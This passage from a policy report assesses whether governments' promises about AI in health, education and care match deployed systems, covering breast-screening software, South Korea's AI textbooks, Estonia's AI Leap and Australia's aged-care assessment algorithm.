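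Vara's developer co-funded and co-wrote that study, and nobody has independently replicated it. The researchers registered it publicly eight months after it began, which makes it harder to rule out changes to the plan. They reported that radiologists spent 43% less time on images that Vara marked as normal, but they measured reading times only in the group that used AI, and images marked as normal are likely to be easier to read anyway. The published evidence covers performance by age and breast density but not by ethnicity or income. The women were not told that AI was involved.

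Limbic Access, the second system, is a chatbot on the website of NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England. It asks people about their symptoms and circumstances and helps classify their referral before they speak to a clinician. Observational studies linked it to a 179% increase in completed referrals among non-binary users and a 29% increase among people from ethnic minorities, relative to their reference groups. If these gains hold up, the chatbot brings care to people the service had failed to reach, as a promise of fair access requires.

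Colbert and colleagues found no public information on whether the chatbot's training data were representative, and no independent framework for evaluating it. The most serious risk is that the chatbot underestimates how ill someone is. The brief reports limited evidence that safeguards such as detecting suicidal thoughts were in place when NHS services introduced the chatbot.

The brief shows that both systems lack independent evaluation and openness to outsiders. It does not show that either government broke a promise, because FUTURE-AI is an expert standard that the governments may not have adopted. The OECD counts Germany as having neither a health AI strategy nor a general AI strategy that addresses health. If a government has promised that AI in health will be transparent, not telling women about Vara is a missing safeguard. If it has made no such promise, not telling them is a different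 kind of failure and a reason to make one.

Vara's developer is also expanding into Egypt and India, but Colbert and colleagues found no public details or results from Vara's use in either country. India published a health AI strategy in February 2026, and one of its five pillars is generating evidence. For now, the entry for India should be "unknown". Results from German screening centres can't be assumed to hold there, since patients, equipment and follow-up care may differ.

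### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of a promise kept also comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial in *The Lancet* in January. About 106,000 women took part. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, so a human read every image.

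Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screening rounds. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Several features of Swedish screening made such a test possible. The programme already invited many women at regular intervals, so the researchers could randomly assign them to the two groups without building a new service. Reading by two radiologists gave them a clear standard for comparison. Sweden's personal identity numbers and health registers allowed them to trace cancers that other doctors found later. The software changed only the reading of the image, so the researchers could measure its effect without redesigning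 the rest of the patient's care.

The trial also required patience, because the researchers needed about two years of follow-up after each screening to count the cancers it had missed. They published interim safety results in 2023, which gave them a chance to detect serious harm early. Public and charitable funders paid for the trial, so its results did not depend on the company that sold the software.

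No form of gap is apparent in this trial, because clinicians stayed in control and researchers measured the benefit by comparing similar groups of patients. However, the trial tested one product in one part of Sweden, and it does not show that the software works equally well for every group of women. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The results also come from trial conditions, so a hospital that later adopts the software will still need to monitor it.

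England ran its own large trial, LungIMPACT. The main difference was that the government had funded AI for 66 trusts more than two and a half years before the results came out.

### Whether delay harms patients

Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Risk of Standing Still* that slow deployment can itself break a promise to patients. They wrote the paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments. In their view, officials examine the risks of a new tool closely but treat doing nothing as safe, even though patients are already coming to harm. In low- and middle-income countries, 8 million people die each year from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Doctors accept the side effects of chemotherapy because untreated cancer is worse, and Agarwal and colleagues ask governments to judge AI in the same way, by comparing it with the care that people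 actually receive.

That care may be very limited. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, and would need more than 5,000 to match the average rate for OECD countries. For a Kenyan patient, the alternative to an AI reading of an X-ray may be no reading at all. A rule that two experts must read every image, which is reasonable in Sweden, could leave her worse off.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that officials often apply similar scrutiny to very different tools, so appointment software waits behind systems that diagnose disease. While they wait for approved tools, patients consult chatbots and clinicians adopt tools without approval, as English doctors did with AI scribes. The longer a health service takes to offer an approved tool, the less control it has over what its staff use instead.

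The argument is strongest where good evidence already exists. If the Swedish results hold elsewhere, screening programmes without the software miss cancers each year that they could have found with it. A ministry that promised early diagnosis but left the software unused would have a gap between policy and practice, however careful its reasons.

WHO/Europe experts concluded that progress on AI in health should be measured by how ready a country is to govern AI, not how fast it deploys it, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. Kluge warns that a biased algorithm can give a patient the wrong diagnosis, and that staff who cannot question a system may make mistakes outside their control. Such harm can spread quickly because hundreds of hospitals may use the same software.

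Readiness alone is also a poor measure, since a country could have excellent rules and no working tools. A better reply to Agarwal and colleagues is that the harm from delay depends on whether the tool works, which enthusiasm does not reliably predict. LungIMPACT's researchers expected faster reports to lead to faster diagnoses, but diagnoses were no faster. A trust that waited for that result before buying software to sort its queue would have done its patients little harm. We cannot infer from the 8 million deaths how many lives AI could save, although they do show how great the need is. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a sepsis alert in San Diego credited with reducing deaths in hospital by 17%, but that study compared patients before and after the alert was introduced, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement.

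The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Agarwal and colleagues want independent regulators, checks for bias and close monitoring after approval. WHO/Europe wants AI to reach patients once it has been tested for safety, fairness and real-world effectiveness. They differ mainly on how much evidence a health service needs before it starts using AI, which can reasonably depend on the care available without it. A hospital with no radiologist can justify starting with less evidence than one with ten, provided it records the results and can stop using the system.

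Evaluation need not cause much delay either. In the Swedish trial, AI was used for about half of the women while researchers were still testing it. The NHS could not equip all its hospitals at once, and it began with 66 of 124 acute trusts. If it had chosen these trusts at random, it could have compared their patients with those at the trusts still waiting and learned whether the tools helped, without delaying the roll-out.

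## Education: commitments and deployed systems

AI is harder to judge in schools than in breast screening, where researchers can count the cancers that radiologists find and miss. A pupil who hands in better work with AI's help may have learned less from doing it. Most of the people affected are also children, who have to attend school and rarely have a say in what software it buys.

### What governments promise schools

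Four promises recur in plans for AI in schools. The most ambitious is personal support for every pupil. South Korea's plan for reforming schools with digital technology, *디지털 기반 교육혁신 방안* (교육부, 2023), called for teaching that fits each pupil's abilities, preferences and pace and leaves out no child. Governments also promise to relieve teachers of routine work, to protect children's data and to give all pupils equal access. The table lists evidence that would show whether a government had kept each promise, and weaker evidence that would not.

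| Promise | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal support for pupils | Pupils learn more than similar pupils without the system, and still do better when they work without it | Pupils log in, or say they like it |
| Relief for teachers | Teachers spend less time on preparation and marking, and quality does not fall | Teachers have accounts |
| Protection of children's data | Contracts and logs show where the data goes, and staff keep it out of unapproved tools | The ministry has published guidelines |
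| Equal access | Use and results are similar across regions, incomes and disabilities | Every school may join |

### South Korea's AI digital textbooks

In January 2023 the ministry announced that schools would start using AI digital textbooks in 2025. Hong (2026) recounts in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* that the software would analyse each pupil's level and pace and adapt the lessons, and teachers would use the data to guide the class. Maths, English, information technology and Korean for special education would come first, and most other subjects would follow by 2028.

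The ministry also planned support for schools. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools*, a US government market report, lists $69.3 million for digital classrooms and $43.2 million to monitor the textbooks in 6,000 schools and train 1,200 "digital tutors" to manage the devices. Training all teachers would cost another $760 million over three years, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). The largest teachers' federation welcomed this as a "balanced approach". For children's data, the ministry issued development guidelines in line with the country's privacy law.

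The ministry did not try the textbooks out first. South Korea's supreme audit institution, the Board of Audit and Inspection, examined the project at the National Assembly's request and published its findings in December 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that the ministry made the decision in seven internal meetings. It held 22 roundtables, forums and workshops around its later announcements, but never asked pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks, when to introduce them or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry also invited publishers to submit textbooks for approval in August 2023 but did not give them key technical standards until December, so they had to redesign their systems.

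In November 2024 the ministry dropped the textbooks for Korean and for technology and home economics, and postponed those for social studies and science to 2027. It said it had weighed the views of schools, experts and regional education offices, Asia Business Daily reported at the time. The regional superintendents had supported the 2025 start and asked for changes only to later subjects. So the ministry did consult people about the pace of the project, but only after it had decided to go ahead.

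Teachers, schools and civic groups objected to the lack of training and devices, the risks to personal data, the subscription fees and the way the ministry assessed the textbooks. As opposition grew in the National Assembly, the ministry dropped compulsory adoption in January 2025 and let each school choose. Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts* cites figures from a member of the National Assembly showing that 2,027 of 11,785 schools (17.2%) had completed the adoption process by mid-February. The ministry put the figure at 30% by including schools that planned to adopt the textbooks. Half of the schools in the city of Daegu had signed up, compared with 6.4% in Seoul and 1% in Sejong, so access depended heavily on where a pupil lived. Later ministry data in The Sun Malaysia's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks* show that 29.1% of elementary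 schools had adopted the textbooks, with lower rates in middle and high schools.

Schools that adopted the textbooks made little use of them. The auditors checked access records at adopting schools from March to May 2025 and found that an average of 8.1% of pupils had used the textbooks on more than ten days, while 60% had never logged in. If about 30% of schools adopted the textbooks and those schools were of typical size, only 2% to 3% of pupils in the intended grades used them on more than ten days. In a July survey of 513 English and maths teachers at adopting schools, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the product was just a digital copy of the paper book and offered little benefit.

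In a more favourable survey from the publishers, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But teachers who see no benefit in a product tend to stop using it, so satisfaction among active users is weak evidence of what other teachers think.

On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, excluding "learning support software using intelligent information technology", as Choi (2025) reports in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. AI textbooks became optional teaching materials and lost their basis for government funding. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* forecast that adoption would fall to 2–3% in the following term and that subscription fees would double to about 100,000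 won. Critics of the change feared that only children with private tutoring would have AI lessons.

The textbooks were clearly never deployed to most of the pupils they were meant for. Politics does not fully explain this. The president who backed the project declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office after an impeachment, and the uncertainty may well have discouraged some schools. The later change in the law explains why the project ended, but it does not explain why most pupils never logged in, because the auditors' figures on use come from the spring of 2025, before the change, and from schools that had chosen the textbooks.

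The state had by then spent 1.41 trillion won (roughly $900 million) on preparation. Based on the audit's estimates, subscription fees would have added about 2.8 trillion won between 2025 and 2028. The ministry expected regional education offices to pay these fees out of their general grants, but had not properly consulted them. The National Assembly may have spared schools a larger mistake, since so little was known about the textbooks' effect on learning. A pilot in a few dozen schools could have revealed the same lack of interest at a small fraction of the cost, and the auditors told the ministry to run one before introducing any new type of textbook.

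More than ten publishers sued the ministry in June 2026 for about 200 billion won. They say the industry invested 800 billion won relying on government policy. A separate constitutional complaint will probably take at least two more years. In late November 2026, 박 (2026) reported in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* that educational technology companies had cut developers and new investment, and that a law to support the industry had stalled.

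The ministry has changed its approach and now supports textbooks about AI. Working teachers will write them for 16 school subjects, and schools will first use them in March 2028. In its press release, *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026), the ministry presents them as a response to teachers having to prepare new material every term. Meanwhile, in a survey of 1,659 teachers by the national curriculum institute, 62.9% said they used generative AI for lessons and assessment, according to Financial News' *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (2026). The ministry's data guidelines were for its own textbooks, so they may offer pupils little protection when teachers use other tools.

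### Special educational needs in England

In England, the law requires that support for children with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND) fit the individual child. Local councils are responsible for much of this work, and they are short of time and money. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, asked how the UK government's principles for responsible AI work out in such services. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies, for 30 to 45 minutes each, and compared the answers with official documents. They identified five challenges for councils:

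- staff use of unapproved AI tools, and the risk to private data
- dependence on a few large suppliers
- a workforce without the necessary skills and training
- a lack of standard definitions and measures of what AI achieves
- unclear human accountability when AI contributes to a decision, illustrated by a near miss in social care

Interviewees working on SEND raised unapproved use of AI tools more often than any other problem. One reported that practitioners were pasting sensitive information about children into general-purpose chatbots. Another said a council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. That figure includes people who used it harmlessly, such as to reword a letter, so it does not show how many shared children's records.

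The government has warned against this in several documents. In 2024 it told civil servants to "never put sensitive information or personal data into these tools", and it also stressed data protection in its *AI Playbook* of 2025. The 2024 guidance was not written for council employees, who are not civil servants, but data protection law applies to them in full. Some councils have their own policies, but one interviewee described such a policy as long-winded, full of jargon and "buried somewhere", and another doubted that having a policy changes what staff do.

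Some councils seem to have a policy that staff do not read or follow, so their compliance is only symbolic. Some staff also seem to have had no training and have no approved tool, which means a safeguard is missing altogether. Seventeen interviews are not enough to establish which problem is more common.

Interviewees also criticised the Department for Education, which they called risk-averse and "slow to act". They said this caution drives staff to unapproved tools, and Agarwal and colleagues argue much the same about health care. The government's 2025 plan urges the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI, so schools and councils are under pressure to hurry while they wait for detailed rules. The department's caution is still defensible, because approving an untested tool for children's records would replace one risk with another and might give staff a false sense of security. A sensible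 first step would be to set short, specific rules on what data staff may enter into which tools, because this does not depend on choosing a product.

Using AI to draft support plans could conflict with the duty to treat each child individually. AI can draft a plan quickly and, as some interviewees pointed out, to a consistent standard even when staff are tired. But parents' biggest fear, according to one interviewee, is that "all the plans will start looking the same". It would be a contrary outcome if a council approved its drafting tool, protected the data and had a trained person check every plan, yet children with different needs still received nearly identical support. Lyu and colleagues report this fear but no cases of it happening. A council could look for cases by comparing how similar its plans were before and after it introduced the tool, and by checking whether more parents challenged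 them.

The researchers describe their findings as illustrative rather than representative. They found their first interviewees through their own contacts, and those people suggested others. Several of the most striking remarks, including those about children's data, policies that change nothing and plans that look alike, come from one consultant, who has designed an AI drafting tool and also warned that "the biggest risk is not doing it". The consultant knows the field well but has a reason to favour such tools. The study cites a survey in which 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI, but later gives 95% as the share of staff using AI, a far stronger claim. The study is good evidence that people in these services know about shadow use with children's data, but weak evidence of how often it happens.

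### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, started with a smaller group: pupils in grades 10 and 11, who are about 16 to 18. According to EdSurge's *AI Won't Replace Educators, But It Is Changing How Students Learn*, younger children do not take part because the government wants them to build basic knowledge first and the education minister favours handwriting in early learning.

A foundation runs the programme, and schools choose whether to join. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the state and the private sector each pay half the cost. Head teachers are responsible for results in their own schools, and nine managers support them across seven regions (Euronews, 2026). The managers give small rural schools somebody to turn to, which matters for the promise of equal access.

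The pupils' app is a version of ChatGPT adapted to Estonian teaching. If a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app asks what she already knows or whether she can think of an example, instead of answering directly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. This is meant to make it harder for pupils to have the app do their work, but it cannot stop them from opening an ordinary chatbot in another window.

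Organisers set two conditions for using the app in schools, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The supplier may not train its model on pupils' conversations, and the app must be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. A lawyer can check whether the contract bans such training. The app's ability to recognise warning signs needs practical tests, because it could miss a pupil in distress or alarm one who is only writing a sad story. Looking for these signs also requires software to examine what pupils write, so pupils lose some privacy for the sake of their welfare.

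Teachers received free access to premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025, along with training and a group in each school where they could compare experiences. Pupils got access considerably later, although the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research, in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, had planned a September 2025 launch for both. The delay looks acceptable because preparing teachers first is itself a safeguard, but that preparation was incomplete. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts, up from 59% in December, and some of them may hardly have used them.

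The programme has otherwise kept close to its plan. About 20,000 pupils took part in the first year, as the ministry had announced, along with about 4,900 teachers, more than the 3,000 expected. AI Leap's *For whom and when* lists another 10,000 grade 10 pupils for autumn 2026. In November, *Estonia*, a page from the EU's education information network Eurydice, announced that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools.

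The results so far cover participation, not learning. According to OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*, a 12-month randomised trial with about 20,000 pupils is under way, with the University of Tartu and Stanford University as research partners. It could produce some of the best evidence anywhere on AI in secondary schools. The trial can show whether the app is better than no app only if some pupils go without it. If every pupil has some version, researchers can learn only which version works better. OpenAI supplies the model and is also helping to study it, so the university researchers should be free to publish whatever they find.

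Estonia shows no visible gap between policy and practice yet, and the effect on pupils' learning is unknown. The ministry scheduled the expansion before the trial had produced any results, much like the chest X-ray programme in England. Organisers say they are free to change the plan if something fails, and a poor trial result would show whether they will.

### New York and Los Angeles set limits

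US school districts have much more freedom to set their own rules than Estonian or South Korean schools. On 2 September 2026 the two largest districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI. Under New York's rules, set out in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), nearly 600,000 children, from the youngest classes to eighth grade (about age 13), may not use it at school for one school year. The city makes exceptions for disabled pupils who need assistive technology, for multilingual learners and for career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons.

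Five pilots are open to up to 50,000 high-school pupils. A trained teacher is always in charge, and time limits are strict. A maths coaching tool, for instance, is limited to 20 minutes a week. A group of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts will assess the ban and the pilots and publish recommendations.

Los Angeles went further and restricted access for all pupils for the 2026–27 school year. Until then, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive. The district says the restriction will apply while it reviews teaching uses and safeguards. Its chief academic officer called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district would adapt as needed (Dale, 2026). The announcement surprised members of the school board, which had set up a committee in June to recommend a policy by the following year. The committee's chair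 still largely agreed with the decision, LAist reports. The district imposed the restriction with much the same lack of consultation as South Korea's ministry, which had introduced AI into schools without asking parents or teachers.

Both restrictions are close to cases in which local practice gives children more protection than national policy requires, and neither shows that a government broke a promise about AI. They make access less equal, since children with a paid chatbot and a helpful parent at home can carry on using AI. They are also hard to enforce. Los Angeles is blocking AI on district-issued devices, but pupils can still use it on their own phones, and Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that companies are building AI into many ordinary digital tools. If the blocks miss most of these tools, the restrictions will become symbolic compliance.

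There is also pressure for limits in Chicago, where school board candidates have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

### How little the research can settle

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the ban by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). He was close to right, though *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review published in November, includes one study that comes near to a counterexample. US middle school pupils with an AI tutor made significant gains on the maths they had practised, but only when the software required three correct answers in a row before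 they could move on. On a later test, the pupils showed no significant improvement overall.

The review draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3%, provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Among the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used a randomised trial or a similar design. Software selected 97 of these for the researchers to read, and 32 met their standard. The software may have wrongly rejected some good studies, and the collection consists mainly of papers that have not yet been published in a journal. Even if the true number of strong studies were twice as high, it would be small for a technology that so many schools already use.

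The evidence is even more limited for children. Of the 52 studies, 42 examine tools for learners. Most of the newer studies of these tools took place in universities, and only five come from US schools. A finding about undergraduates who chose their course may not apply to a 12-year-old who is less interested in the lesson.

The studies do suggest that the kind of use matters. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it produced the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD similarly concluded that pupils' gains with AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once they lose access. Learners also often report a better experience with AI even when they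 have learned no more, so a ministry should not treat a satisfaction survey as evidence of learning.

So nobody can yet say whether governments are keeping their promise of personal support. A minister who tells parents that AI will improve their children's learning is expressing a hope, although the lack of evidence does not show that AI fails pupils. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last for years, and some of the follow-up tests came only three days to a week later. A government could honestly promise to test each system on its own pupils, with no AI allowed in the final test. It could also promise to stop using any system that does not help, and parents could check whether it had kept both promises.

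The promise that AI will reduce teachers' workload has somewhat better support. In a study in England, AI reduced the time teachers spent preparing lessons, with no detectable loss in the quality of their plans. A newer study in Türkiye had less encouraging results. Secondary teachers given a general AI tool used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they hardly revised. Their pupils became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had below-average results to begin with. This study is not enough to establish whether AI widens gaps between pupils, and Walker and colleagues found little other new evidence.

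## Care: commitments and deployed systems

There is no test of how well a carer looks after someone that is comparable to the tests schools give pupils. Care here means support for older and disabled people, at home or in an institution, and child protection, in which officials decide whether to step in when a child may be at risk.

Part of the difficulty is that in care the relationship is the service. A patient loses nothing if software helps read an X-ray faster. But if a machine lifts a woman out of bed, she may lose the few minutes in which a carer would have chatted with her and noticed that her hip hurt, though the home's records would still show that she got up on time.

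Many people who receive care also find it hard to complain, because they have dementia, are small children, or depend on the person they would be complaining about. *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Australian Senate by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, argues that complaints place too heavy a burden on vulnerable people and may re-traumatise those who have lived in institutions. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people well.

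Relatives provide much of the world's care unpaid, and families pay privately for additional care. If a daughter puts a camera in her father's kitchen, no auditor inspects it and no register lists it.

### Care robots in Japan and Singapore

Japan's government has promoted care robots for more than a decade, as the population aged and care homes struggled to recruit. The term covers machines that lift people, sensors that warn staff when a resident leaves bed, and robots that talk or keep people company. Only some use AI. The promise was that machines would take over heavy work and help older people stay independent, leaving staff more time for residents. Keeping that promise requires someone to check that staff spend the time saved on residents.

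In its New Robot Strategy of 2015, the Japanese government aimed for a domestic care-robot market of 50 billion yen by 2020, and for 80% of people to be willing to use such robots. Neither target measured use, and a robot that a care home bought but never used would still have counted towards the first.

Japan's national government had spent more than $300 million on care robot research and development by 2018, according to the anthropologist James Wright, who observed robots in a Japanese care home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Yet in a 2019 survey of over 9,000 care institutions, only about 10% had introduced any care robot. In a 2021 study of 444 people who provided care at home, 2% had experience with one.

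The home that Wright observed tried three robots. Staff gave up on Hug, a lifting machine, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time they wanted to spend with residents. Paro, a robotic seal, was more popular, but one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise classes while a staff member stood beside it, repeating its instructions and copying its movements. The robots gave staff new tasks and left them less time for residents, the opposite of what the policy promised.

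One home cannot represent a country, and a larger study found more encouraging results. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared nursing homes across Japan. Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the researchers used regional differences in subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. In later work, the same researchers linked robots to less use of restraints and fewer pressure sores. These studies provide better evidence than Wright's on staffing and physical care, but they do not show whether anyone talked to residents more. The results also depend on the machine, since a bed sensor needs far less attention than Pepper.

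These findings are hard to reconcile with the AI-Family Integration Index, in which Japan scores 8.7 out of 10 for practice. Mahajan writes that Japan and South Korea have "normalized robotic caregiving in eldercare". But nine in ten institutions lacked the technology in 2019, so it was not normal then, although homes have probably bought more sensors since. Singapore scores 9.6, and Mahajan's main example from care there is "emotionally intelligent robotics". Singapore's entry should be "unknown" without figures on how many homes use such robots or accounts from residents.

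### Australia's home-care assessment tool

Australia's government wrote firmer promises to older people into law. The Aged Care Act 2024, in force since 1 November 2025, followed a royal commission that uncovered severe failings. It gives older people the right to make their own decisions about their care and to be treated with dignity and respect. It also requires the government to design a system that helps people stay at home if they wish. But the Inspector-General of Aged Care points out that the rights bind only care providers, although the royal commission intended them to bind the government as well. The Act specifies no consequences if the government neglects its duties.

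A computer program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) helps decide how much support each person receives under the Support at Home programme. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, explained the steps:

1. A trained assessor meets the older person, usually at home, and enters the clinical information into the tool.
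2. The software applies the government's Aged Care Rules to that information.
3. A second person, the assessor's delegate, signs off the result.

In the second step, one algorithm assigns the person to one of eight funding levels and another sets her priority. According to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, the tool combines 11 validated measures, and their error rates compound. If each measure were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹). The real effect is probably smaller because not every error changes the funding level.

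Human oversight requires the power to overrule a result, and the delegate does not have it. If the answers are correct but the level is plainly too low, she can only approve it. The government could still reasonably say that humans take part at the start and end of the process.

Assessors used to be able to override the tool. The department's guide of May 2025 allowed it, but its November manual expressly forbade it, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. Providers and assessors said they learned of the change only a few days before it took effect. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided on the change in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the department published guidance that allowed overrides about a year after the government had decided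 to end them. Officials also acknowledged that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm, Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

Rae defends the rules by saying they "have to be the same for everyone", because that makes the system fair and consistent. He also credits this approach with shortening the queue. Waits for an assessment had reached ten months at worst, and by July 2026 the median was under a month. The queue was a real problem. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. But software can apply the same rules to everyone and still let a clinician correct the few results that make no sense. If such cases are as rare as Rae says, correcting them would hardly lengthen the queue.

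### How often the tool gets it wrong

Rae supports his claim by noting that only half a percent of 260,000 assessments between September and March, or about 1,300, led to a request for review. The count starts two months before the new rules took effect, so it includes people whose assessors could still overrule the tool. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, an opposition text, cites figures that officials gave the Senate, which show 989 requests in the five months after 1 November, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is a rise from about 14 a month to almost 200.

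An increase in assessments does not explain the rise in requests for review. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so fewer than one in a thousand led to a request that year, compared with one in 200 on Rae's figures. Even so, requests are a poor measure of error. Some people ask for a review of a correct result, and others accept a wrong one because they are ill, confused or unaware that they can object. The Inspector-General notes that a survey of retirement village residents, with 2,451 responses, found widespread confusion about eligibility, support levels and how to get services.

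The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had run the system unreasonably. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a way to seek review and publish the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

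The department replied that it had tested the tool's questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023 and used more than 200,000 later assessments to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. Batt's claim that there was no trial at all is therefore too strong, but nobody seems to have tested the final version before the department made it binding.

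The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong. The evidence therefore shows that a safeguard was missing, but not whether, or how often, outcomes went against the commitments. The Inspector-General wants a review of whether the priority algorithm properly reflects cognitive impairment and the combined effect of several needs. A bias audit comparing people with and without dementia would help answer that.

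SBS News reports that John Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before his funding came through. He and his wife, who received a reduced-rate state pension, had paid $2,000 themselves for a ramp and a rented fall monitor. His daughter called the late funding "an absolute kick in the guts". MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) reports hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocates. The organisation represents people with motor neurone disease, which can progress so quickly that an assessment is soon out of date.

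Such accounts show the harm that delay and low funding can do, but not how much of that harm the algorithm caused. The Inspector-General also blames a shortage of funded places, high co-payments and slow approval of equipment. Even a person given the correct level and priority may have to wait, and may receive only part of the funding at first.

### Who should be able to overrule it

In early July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, despite opposition from the governing Labor party, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). Just before the vote, the government had offered a narrower route for unusual cases. The table compares both proposals with the existing review, using Rae's description of the government's plan in July and Aged Care Insite's summary of the bill.

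| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | People already assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing review | The older person or a supporter | A reviewer, within 90 days | Can ask for a review |
| Government's plan | The assessment organisation | The head of the department | Must seek a new assessment |
| Senate's bill | The assessor | The assessor | Can have a backdated reassessment if assessed since 1 November 2025 |

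Under the government's plan, the assessor who met the applicant could say that the result was wrong but could not correct it. This would give the department more control over spending and consistency, but would also add a step for frail people with the most complicated cases, and Rae accepted that some would wait longer. Decisions would be faster under the bill, but assessors might treat similar people differently. The department could limit that risk by requiring written reasons for overrides and checking a sample of them.

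By late November, assessors still could not overrule the tool. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law, and that the Inspector-General had asked for one by the end of the year. The government expects its own route to open in January 2027 and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year. It has also created an urgent pathway for people with motor neurone disease.

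These are real responses to criticism. But the government created the original gap by removing a safeguard that already worked, and then relied on the tool for thousands of decisions a week. It therefore cannot explain the gap as a delay, as a ministry that had not yet built a safeguard could.

### Whether a rule-based tool counts as AI

The department told The Medical Republic that it was "not aware" of anyone using AI to assess older people, and that the IAT was a "classification algorithm". The department is right under a narrow definition of AI. Auditors describe the algorithm as rules-based, meaning that it applies rules written by people and doesn't learn patterns from data. A recital in the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by humans from its definition of AI. Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* might well include the IAT, because they refer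 to complex information systems in general.

Whether the tool is labelled AI affects which promises apply. If it is not AI, the department can argue that Australia's AI ethics principles do not cover it, and a critic who relies on those principles alone starts from a weak premise. But the Robodebt recommendations and the rights in the Aged Care Act do not depend on the technology. Australia's information commissioner, who examined 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, used a definition covering any technology that automates a decision-making process. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* reports that the IAT fits this definition and that agencies were not open enough about how they used such systems.

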